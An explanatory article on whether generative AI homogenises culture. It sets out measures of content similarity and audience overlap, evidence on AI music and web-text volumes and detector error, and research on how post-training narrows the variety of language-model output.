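# Cultural homogenisation and shared experience when generative AI makes most music, news and video

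## What shared cultural experience is and how convergence is measured

Cultural homogenisation is the growing similarity of different people's songs, stories, programmes and styles. Shared cultural experience is what members of a group have in common because they have heard, read or watched the same things, such as a hit single, a televised cup final or the news on election night. Generative AI, software that makes text, images, sound or video on request, is relevant to both because it can produce new songs, articles and clips faster than any studio or newsroom, and can make one for a single person.

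Researchers use "homogenisation" to mean two different things. In work on AI and creativity, it means that the works are similar. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), a paper on an interface meant to counter the effect, notes that language models give converging answers when different users set them the same creative task. In work on recommendation, it means that audiences consume similar things. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, apply the word to users who consume similar content although their underlying tastes differ. Either kind can occur without the other. People in a town might all hear different songs that sound alike, which is homogenisation only in the first sense, or all watch the same ten very different films, which is homogenisation only in the second.

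Content convergence means that works become more alike in style, theme or substance, regardless of who consumes them. Audience overlap is the chance that two people picked at random have consumed the same work.

### Four combinations

Convergence and overlap can both be high. Chart radio comes close to this when every station in a country rotates the same forty songs and the songs follow much the same pattern. Overlap can also be high while the works differ widely. If a country has one television channel and it shows the news, a football match and a play in one evening, most colleagues will have seen all three by the next morning. Convergence and overlap can also both be low, as when two readers leave a large library with books that have neither author nor subject in common.

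The remaining combination, in which works sound alike but no two people hear the same one, gets the least discussion. Suppose ten thousand people each ask a music generator for a sad acoustic ballad about a break-up, and each hears only their own result. The ballads may well have the same tempo and chords and draw on the same rhymes, but nobody can hum one to a friend and expect the friend to know it.

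Some people already listen mainly to AI music they made themselves. Suno is a service that makes a complete song from a typed request. In *Nobody wants to tell me why they only listen their own suno slop* (The Verge, May 2026), the journalist Terrence O'Brien found users on its Reddit forum who said they had more or less given up Spotify for their own output. One reported 2,239 plays of his own AI music in a year. These posts show that the habit exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. According to *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the company's chief executive, 90% of Suno's daily users make something. Neume, a smaller AI music company, reported in *Analysis of 123,000 AI-generated songs reveals a creation-consumption paradox* (2026) that nearly half of the songs in its sample had never been played. These are the company's own figures, and they measure only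 the audience, not whether the unheard songs resemble one another.

### The software that makes works and the software that distributes them

A generative model is a program that developers train on a very large collection of examples, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts them well. It then produces new items by making the same kind of prediction repeatedly. A text model assigns a probability to every possible next word, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Music generators can work in a similar way on sound. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, told Sequoia Capital that his company models raw sound waves and leaves out music theory. He said a model given the twelve tones of Western music "will only ever produce those 12 tones". Because the model draws from probabilities, the same request yields a different song each time, but patterns common in the training examples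 turn up more often than rare ones.

In post-training, after a model has learned from data, developers tune it towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer, for instance by having raters compare two answers and making the preferred kind more likely. *Seeing the Hivemind* cites theoretical work by Zhang and colleagues, which finds that this tuning has the side effect of favouring familiar responses and cutting off unusual ones.

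A recommender is software that ranks items for each user from records of past behaviour. The simplest kind ranks the most popular items first for everyone. Chaney and colleagues point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) that such a system represents all users in the same way and so pulls them all towards the same items. Personalised systems infer a few hidden traits for each user and item from past choices, and pair users with items that match. Neither kind fully controls what people consume. In Anwar and colleagues' simulation, each user weighs the system's signal against private guesses about the item's quality and how well it fits their taste.

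Broadly, the generative model affects how similar works are, and the recommender affects who encounters which work. A service that generates a new song for each listener affects both, because it has no catalogue from which two listeners could receive the same song.

People use these models to very different degrees. A model generates a machine-made work wholly or almost wholly from a prompt, while a person makes a machine-assisted work using AI for part of the job. A singer who writes her own melody and asks a model for a drum track has made a machine-assisted song. This distinction now affects payment on YouTube, which restricted payouts for AI-generated music in December 2026, according to Flynn's *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (2026). EconoTimes' *YouTube Tightens Subscription-Payout Rules for Fully AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that the policy excludes fully AI-made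 tracks from subscription payouts, while music with partial AI involvement may still qualify if people contributed to it. Some works fall between the two categories, such as a song whose maker generates forty versions, keeps one and rewrites its chorus.

### Measuring how alike works are

The usual measure of content convergence starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts, images or recordings so that works with similar meaning or sound get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the similarity of two works is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. This equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.

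For a whole collection, researchers average over every pair. With n works whose embeddings are x₁ to xₙ:

mean pairwise similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summing over all pairs with i < j

If three songs have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, their mean pairwise similarity is 0.6. For a hundred songs, the mean covers 4,950 pairs. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, lists this measure in its distance form (one minus the similarity) and calls cosine the most common choice for embeddings.

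Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues applied the measure to real writing in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). They computed the similarity of every pair of petitions posted in the same country in the same week, then compared the change in countries whose users gained an AI writing tool with the change elsewhere. The weekly mean similarity was 0.240 before the tool arrived, and access to the tool raised it by 0.056, or 23%. The 0.240 figure means little by itself because it depends on the embedding model and, according to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), on the length of the texts. A comparison like this one is more informative because the same model scores both groups of petitions.

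A single similarity score also doesn't show in what way works are alike. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared programs that contestants submitted to the same contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. He measured their similarity in two ways, using short runs of literal code and embeddings meant to capture the approach. The code had grown more alike as AI assistants spread, but he found no evidence that the approaches had. Works can also seem to come from different cultures but follow the same template. For example, a model might write one story about Amina, who cooks jollof for her grandmother, and another about Yuki, who cooks ramen for hers. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) proposes a test that blanks out the cultural markers and measures how many word sequences the remaining texts share. If blanking the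 markers makes the stories much more alike, and more so than blanking random words does, they come from one template.

### Measuring how far audiences overlap

Suppose each person in a population chooses one work, and a fraction pᵢ of them choose work i. The chance that a randomly picked person chose that work is pᵢ, the chance that two randomly picked people both did is pᵢ², and adding over all the works gives

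audience overlap = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

If three television channels have audience shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the overlap is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so two viewers picked at random have a 38% chance of having watched the same channel. Competition authorities calculate the same sum for firms' market shares. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, uses percentages, which multiplies the result by 10,000, so the three channels would score 3,800. It generally treats a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated.

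One divided by the overlap gives the effective number, which is the number of equally popular works that would produce the same overlap. For the three channels it is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The ecologist Lou Jost explained the reasoning in *Entropy and diversity* (2006). A community of sixteen equally common species is, on any ordinary understanding, twice as diverse as one of eight, so a good measure should double between them, as effective numbers do. There are several formulas for effective numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare and common types. The exponential of Shannon entropy, for example, gives 2.8 for the same three channels, so effective numbers from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula.

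The formula assumes one choice per person, but people make many. If every viewer splits the evening across all three channels in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, the shares of viewing time still give 0.38, although everybody has watched all three. Fletcher and Nielsen (2017) make this point about news in *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?* One outlet may reach half the population and another only 5%, but that is not evidence of a split audience if many people use both. They use a method developed by the audience researchers Webster and Ksiazek, which measures the proportion of the population that uses both outlets in a pair and counts the pair as linked if that proportion exceeds what chance would produce, which is 2.5% for these two outlets. Webster and Ksiazek applied it to 236 American television channels and websites in 2009, most of them with small audiences, and found nearly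 all of them linked to one another. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a pair just above chance counts as much as a pair whose audiences coincide.

To compare two people, Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both have consumed by the number that at least one of them has consumed. Two listeners with ten songs each and four in common score 4/16, or 0.25. None of these figures measures common knowledge, which depends on whether the two listeners know about each other's listening.

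A field experiment at The Washington Post shows why the spread of an audience's attention and the overlap between its members need separate measurement. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,561 readers who searched the same archive, some of whom also saw an AI-written answer above the results. Attention became more spread out in that group, with the entropy-based effective number of topics rising from 44.4 to 46.4. Each reader's consumption of the most widely read topics also rose by 69%. Both were possible because readers with AI answers took in 82% more information overall. The widely read topics' share of each person's consumption fell from about 50% to 46%. The experiment measured overlap in topics, and two people can encounter the same topic without reading the same article.

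### A hundred private songs

Suppose a hundred people each hear one song that a model generated for them alone, and the songs have a mean similarity of 0.9. No two people have heard the same song, so the overlap is zero. (The sum of squared shares gives 0.01, but all of that comes from the chance of picking the same person twice, an error that vanishes in a large population.) This audience would look almost uniform if measured only by the similarity of the songs, and completely fragmented if measured only by overlap.

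One formula joins the two measures. The mathematicians Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, devised it for ecology, where the standard indices rated six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. If Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of works i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, then

diversity = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ, summing over all i and j

The sum is the expected similarity between the works two randomly chosen people consumed. If different works have zero similarity, only the squared shares remain, and the formula gives the ordinary effective number. The table shows the results for the three channels and the hundred private songs when the similarity between different works is 0.9 (very alike) or 0.2 (mostly different).

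| Situation | Audience overlap | Mean similarity | Effective number of works | Effective number, allowing for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three channels, similar programmes | 0.38 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.07 |
| Three channels, different programmes | 0.38 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.98 |
| A hundred private songs, similar | 0 | 0.9 | 100 | 1.11 |
| A hundred private songs, different | 0 | 0.2 | 100 | 4.81 |

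The joint figure is the better measure of variety because it doesn't count a hundred near-copies as a hundred different songs. Only the overlap measures what people have in common. Three similar channels have a joint figure of 1.07 and a hundred similar private songs have one of 1.11, but more than a third of the channels' viewers can discuss last night's programme with a random stranger, while none of the songs' listeners can discuss what they heard.

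### Individual and collective diversity

Individual diversity is how varied one person's output or consumption is, and collective diversity is how varied a whole group's is. One can be high while the other is low. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) gives the example of a system that recommends the same five very different items to every user. Each list is diverse, but the lists taken together are no more diverse than any one of them.

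*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated individual AI-assisted stories as more creative than unassisted ones, but the AI-assisted stories were more similar to each other. Rated creativity is a judgement of a single story, so it doesn't measure individual diversity. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) defines collective diversity as one minus the average similarity between two works drawn from the group. It also considers the case where everyone adopts the same AI system and copies its output. The group's diversity then equals the diversity of the system's output, however much the users differ from one another.

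Anwar and colleagues place genres on a line and split the variety in a population's consumption into how far people's average choices differ from each other and how widely each person ranges. If jazz is at 0 and punk is at 1, two listeners who each play half jazz and half punk have the same average, 0.5, so the variance between them is 0 and the variance within each one's listening is 0.25. If one plays only jazz and the other only punk, the variance between them is 0.25 and the variance within each one's listening is 0. Total plays are half jazz and half punk in both cases, so the two cases can't be told apart from the totals alone.

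## How much media machines make and how much of it people choose

AI now generates about half of the new music that Deezer, a French streaming service, receives, and most of the text in about half of new English-language web articles. It generates a far smaller share of what people listen to, and probably of what they read. This difference matters for both kinds of homogenisation. A song that nobody plays adds nothing to audience overlap, and it doesn't affect the result of Leinster and Cobbold's formula because its audience share is zero. It still counts if a researcher averages similarity over every song in a catalogue, so large numbers of unheard songs can make the catalogue look more uniform without changing what anybody hears.

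### Music

In January 2025, when Deezer began running software that detects AI music, fully AI-generated tracks made up about 10% of its daily uploads. By January 2026 it was receiving 60,000 such tracks a day, according to Briefly's *Apple Music doesn't want to trick you with AI songs*, and by April their share had reached about 44%, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 a day for June, though the 50% in its title applies only to that month's peak days. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), written for Deezer in October, repeats both figures, so either growth had paused or the company had not updated them.

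Wendel also put the total at more than 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer reported 13.4 million for 2025, and eight months at 90,000 a day would add about 22 million, for a total of about 35 million. The rest may be older tracks that the software found in the existing catalogue.

The software looks for traces that generative models leave in the audio. These traces differ from model to model and are usually too faint to hear. Deezer says the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If some 90,000 human tracks arrive each day, that is at most nine false alarms a day, too few to affect the count. The miss rate is less certain, because the software may not recognise traces left by a generator that Deezer has no examples of. The count also excludes machine-assisted songs.

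Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, against 8% across its whole catalogue. Most large services put royalties into one pool and divide it in proportion to streams, so someone can upload thousands of generated songs, set bots to play them, and take money from the pool without having any listeners. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* describes some of the tactics, such as making tracks just over thirty seconds long so that they earn royalties. If 85% of the streams are fraudulent, people's own listening to fully AI-generated music makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

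Apple Music's figures are close to that. According to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*, Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks it receives were "100% AI" and that these tracks made up less than 0.5% of usage. Barmack (2026) gave much the same numbers in August in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*.

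Comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of streams exaggerates the contrast, however, because uploads are all new while streams include decades of older songs. Suppose new releases took a tenth of all streams and AI tracks took 1%. AI would then account for a tenth of listening to new music. The companies' figures don't separate new releases from old ones.

Many people also have some AI music without knowing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a poll by the research company Ipsos in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. These are different groups of people, so the two figures don't show how many individuals were mistaken. One AI track is also enough for someone to be counted in the 57%. If everybody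 had saved 500 tracks and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, an AI share of only 0.17% would put at least one in 57% of collections. The 57% is therefore compatible with the tiny listening shares at Deezer and Apple.

### Written text

Estimates of how much text AI writes range from 9% to 50%. Three of the studies used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Pew Research Center, covers pages in English. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only new articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers a sample of pages in all languages. A fourth study, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), used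 articles collected directly from newspapers.

| Study | Sample | What counts as AI | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages archived in July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, archived from 2019 to August 2026 | Containing AI-generated or AI-edited text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% in August 2026 |
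| Graphite | 55,400 English articles published from 2020 to March 2026 | More than half AI text | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | About 50% of new articles |
| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 US newspaper articles, June to September 2025 | Wholly or partly AI-generated | Pangram | 9.1% |

Much of the gap between 10% and 50% comes from the age of the pages. Pew counted everything in the archive, including pages older than ChatGPT, which could hardly have come from it. Pew found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Graphite grouped pages by the quarter in which they appeared and counted only articles and listicles, the kind of writing that firms produce in bulk to attract search traffic.

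Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since the start of 2025. The agency suspects that it levelled off because publishers found such articles did badly in search. Yet Visokay and colleagues found that AI text has been spreading faster across the web as a whole, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, against 4.6 points a year in the two years before. If AI kept writing half of new articles, its share of the whole web would still rise, but by less each year unless the web was also turning over faster. AI text is therefore probably growing outside Graphite's sample, perhaps in business and product pages or in old pages that their owners have rewritten with AI.

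Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for sites that many other well-linked sites link to. In the top tier, which holds platforms and institutions such as WordPress.org and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the lowest tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant, 27.5% did. The two lowest tiers supplied 78.8% of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021, but they also hold 70.5% of all pages, so they would have supplied most of the growth even if AI text had spread evenly.

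PageRank also gives a rough way to weight pages by attention, since a site's score can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. The top tier has about 4% of the pages but 30% of that time. Such a person would find AI text on between 15% and 21% of the pages they visited, compared with 24% of pages picked at random. This is only an indication, because real readers also arrive through search engines and feeds. In a separate study, Graphite found that AI articles largely fail to appear in Google and ChatGPT. It suspects that they get less traffic than human articles but has not measured it.

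Newspapers show a similar pattern. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% at smaller ones, though their circulation figures are mostly from 2019 and cover about half the papers. The pattern differs within The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, where the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles, and prominent guest contributors wrote many of the flagged pieces. The team checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. The articles date from summer 2025, so current use may well be higher.

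The two larger studies found opposite patterns by language. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8% of English-only web pages contained AI text, against 17.0% of pages with no English. In American newspapers, the figures were 8.0% for English articles and 31.0% for others. Most of the flagged articles in other languages were in Spanish, and Russell and colleagues suggest that bilingual local outlets rely on translation and other automation. Translation alone probably didn't trigger the detector, because when Russell and colleagues machine-translated 300 English articles into twelve languages, the scores for AI authorship fell by 13% on average.

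### How detectors err

A detector makes two kinds of error. It misses some AI text, and it flags some human text. If it catches a fraction s of AI pages, wrongly flags a fraction f of human pages, and flags a fraction q of all pages, the true share of AI pages is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Researchers estimate f by running the detector on text written before ChatGPT, where almost any flag must be a false alarm. To estimate s, they need text that they know a machine wrote.

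Pew and Visokay and colleagues used the same archive, one month apart, and relied mainly on the same detector, yet Pew found AI in 10% of English pages and Visokay and colleagues in 32.8% of English-only ones. Pew's figure is the raw share of flagged pages, which the formula can correct for detector error. In Pew's samples from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages, and Visokay and colleagues found that it catches about 72% of fully AI-generated English text of kinds it was not trained on. The corrected share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%, so detector error of that size explains only a small part of the gap. Other differences could explain more of it. Visokay and colleagues seem to have set the detector to flag more readily, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. They also dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and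 reweighted the rest to match the archive as a whole. For now, 10% and a third are best treated as a low and a high estimate. Both studies found AI text most common on .com addresses and rarest on .edu and .gov ones.

The corrected figures depend heavily on s, the share of AI text that the detector catches. In tests with text from 2023-era models, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English, so the correction nearly triples whatever it flags beyond false alarms. The 17.0% figure for pages without English is too high if Open Pangram catches more than 36% of text from today's models, and too low if it catches less. The false alarm rate also varies. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that mixed English with another language. These errors clustered within sites, so Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates caused them.

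A detector accurate enough to estimate the share of AI text can still be unreliable on a single text. If 100 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, a detector that catches 72% of AI pages (s = 0.72) and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones (f = 0.045) will flag 72 AI pages and about 40 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged pages will be human-written. Other detectors do much better. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram's maker, cite an outside test in which Pangram's commercial version flagged 0.08% of human texts, which is negligible beside the 9.1% share they found. Even so, there may be no way to settle an individual case. Visokay and colleagues report that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denied using AI, and the organisers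 had reached no conclusion when the study appeared.

Articles that a model drafts and a person then rewrites are the hardest to classify, and many writers now produce them. Graphite tested its three detectors on articles that GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from summaries, and each missed fewer than 2% on average, but it didn't test any that a person had rewritten. If more writers edit their AI drafts, or if newer models are harder to detect, the plateau Graphite found could partly be due to detectors missing more AI articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* similarly cautions that many articles are no longer purely human or purely machine work.

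### Video

Evidence on video is thinner, and much of it comes from the feeds of test accounts. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software and has a commercial interest in the subject, has run such tests on YouTube and TikTok. In 2025 it opened a new YouTube account and classed about a fifth of the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos, as AI-generated. That figure measures what YouTube showed one account, not the share of AI-generated videos among those people upload or choose to watch. A new account has no viewing history, so its feed may differ greatly from a long-time user's, and an account opened in another country or on another day could have been shown a different mix.

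The tests show that AI video reaches at least some viewers who never asked for it. Interest was weaker where people had to seek it out. Barmack compares AI music with Sora, OpenAI's video app, which has since closed. By his account, Sora produced plenty of striking clips that few people wanted to watch.

### What platforms let listeners find

Low listening figures for AI songs on Deezer are not good evidence of low demand, because those songs have less chance of reaching listeners than other songs. The company keeps every track its software flags as AI-generated out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and gives this as the reason AI music gets so few streams. Listeners can still search for these tracks or follow links to them. Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks, albums and artists from search results as well.

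Spotify also restricts recommendations, but by a different test. In August 2026 it announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles whose name and pictures appear to represent a person who doesn't exist. It leaves these profiles out of its recommendations by default, although listeners who follow one can still receive its music. The badge depends on the artist's identity rather than how the music was made, so a real person who releases fully generated songs under their own name would not receive it. Since August, Apple has required record labels and distributors to identify any track in which generative AI made a material part, and listeners will see a "Made With AI" label. A generated backing track could be enough for Apple's label, but not for Deezer's tag, which covers only fully generated music, or for Spotify's badge.

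Some services remove AI songs altogether. According to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*, Apple automatically removes an AI song if most of its streams turn out to be manipulated. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would take down AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. Bandcamp, a shop where musicians sell directly to fans, has banned AI-generated music. *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Spotify removed more than 50 million "AI slop and spam" tracks from recommendations over the past year and deleted more than 75 million spam tracks. The 50 million may still be on the service, as *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (Holt, 2026) points out. These totals are hard to interpret because neither counts AI music separately, and Spotify had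 already given the figure of 75 million in September 2025.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI songs would find an audience if the platforms let them. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in mid-2025, a year before Spotify announced that it would leave AI Personas out of its recommendations. This is only one band, and some people may have listened out of curiosity. But AI music does no better on Apple Music than on Deezer, even though Music In Africa's account of Apple's measures mentions removals and penalties but no blanket exclusion from recommendations. Apple's editors choose much of what the service promotes, however, so AI songs may have had little exposure there either.

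People's stated preferences are also mixed. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 41% wanted to filter it out. A platform could learn much more by lifting its exclusion of AI tracks for a random group of listeners and comparing how often they skipped, saved and replayed those tracks and new human ones. Labels would complicate the test, because few listeners can recognise an AI song by ear and some may skip a track only because of its label.

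People also disagree about whether AI-generated songs belong in the charts. Billboard, which compiles the main American music charts, already uses Deezer's detector to identify AI-generated tracks in them. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 60% of people said that fully AI-generated songs should stay out of the major charts, up from 52% a year earlier. Charts introduce songs to people who weren't looking for them, so a ban would close one of the main ways an AI-generated song could become widely known.

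## Why generative models produce similar works

A text model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in its training text would write work about as varied as that text. The models people use produce less varied work. Some of this narrowing comes from sampling settings that favour likely words, and much of it comes from post-training.

### Learning the frequencies of past work

For each word a text model predicts during training, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training examples.

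The same holds for choices larger than a word. If half the sad ballads in a collection use a piano, 30% a guitar and 20% a synthesiser, a model that gives these styles probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average penalty of 1.03. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a higher average penalty, 1.26, so further training moves it towards the collection's mix.

The first model's probabilities match the shares of the three television channels in the earlier example. Two people who separately ask it for a sad ballad will therefore get the same style 38% of the time, and the effective number of styles is 2.6. The model is as varied as its sources, but it cannot correct a glut of one style, because it normally handles each request with no record of what it has made for other people. Human songwriters can hear that piano ballads are everywhere and write something else.

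### Drawing likely words

Two common settings can make a model's most likely outputs even more likely. Temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the ballad probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the effective number of styles falls to 2.0. Top-p keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a limit such as 0.9 and discards the rest. Both settings act on each word in turn rather than on whole styles, so the ballad figures show only the direction of the effect.

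Developers use these settings because unlikely words can ruin a text. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, raised the temperature of Meta's Llama-2-chat to 1.5 and removed the top-p limit. Only 51% of the book reviews the model then wrote passed an automatic coherence test. At settings that kept the text readable, the reviews were still much less varied than human ones.

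### Moving probability towards preferred answers

When developers post-train a model on raters' comparisons, a second program learns from the raters' choices to give any answer a score, called the reward. Training then raises the model's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its old probabilities. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible result has a simple form:

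new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of all the products, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the three ballad styles with β = 0.5.

| Style | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward / β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.5 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.78 |
| Guitar | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
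| Synthesiser | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The effective number of styles falls from 2.6 to 1.5, and two people who make the same request now get the same style 65% of the time. The size of the shift depends on β. With β = 5 the effective number would be 2.5, almost unchanged, while with β = 0.1 more than 99% of the ballads would use a piano. If β is small, a modest preference shared by raters is enough to cause this, even if they don't dislike synthesisers.

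Raters may also prefer whatever is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward as the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its old probability. Putting this into the formula gives

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If all three ballad styles are equally good and α equals β, each old probability is squared. This gives the same result as a temperature of 0.5. Piano ballads make up 66% of the output, although no rater thought the piano was better.

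To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. The raters did, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure predictability. This is good evidence of a preference for predictable text, but it doesn't show why the preference exists. Predictable answers may also be clearer, in which case some of the preference is a judgement of quality.

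The formula describes an ideal end point for one kind of training. Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers without using a reward.

### How much variety post-training removes

Wu and colleagues use the term "generative monoculture" for outputs that vary less than the human work a model learned from. They took ten human reviews of each of 742 books from the website Goodreads, had models review the same books, and used a classifier to mark each review as positive or negative. Human reviews were almost unanimously positive for 2.8% of the books. That share was 5.9% for Llama-2 before post-training, 44.7% for Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and 82.1% for Llama-2-chat, which developers had also tuned on human preferences. It was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tuned models were therefore much further from the human reviewers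 than the model that had only learned to predict text.

Vicuna and Llama-2-chat differ in both training data and training method, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the method alone. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could separate the stages better in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* because the makers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, publish a copy of the model after each stage. They collected 16 answers to every prompt from 13 versions on 15 tasks and calculated an effective number of different answers, which can range from 1 to 16. This number fell from about 3.4 before post-training to about 1.8 after it.

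Most of the loss came from imitation. One line of Olmo models learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models, and it lost 62% of its variety at that stage. Another line, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, lost 38% at the imitation stage and a further 23 percentage points when developers tuned it on preferences. Both lines ended with little more than a third of their original variety. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to training on rewards kept 93%. In this family, then, narrow examples did more damage than rewards. However, the rewards were for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions, not for pleasing readers, so these results don't test the ballad example.

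In fiction, tuning reduced the effective number of different stories per prompt from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The versions that kept their variety won only about half of theirs. In one model line, the wording became much more varied while the meanings converged, so a comparison of vocabulary alone would have shown variety rising.

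Some of the narrowing does not harm culture, because some of the answers that disappear are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of Python programming problems. Wu and colleagues found that models' solutions to programming problems were more than twice as accurate as the average human solution but used fewer algorithms. Music and fiction have no correct answers, so the loss of wrong answers explains less of their narrowing, though some of the stories that disappeared were presumably incoherent.

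The chat format also contributes to this similarity. Developers wrap each request in a template with markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers narrow the range of stories a model writes, even at high temperature.

### Similar answers from different companies

If each company's model narrowed towards different answers, people could restore variety by using different services. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in this way in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that users had typed to a chatbot and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. Their main results cover 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times.

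In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average embedding similarity between pairs of answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, reached 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models.

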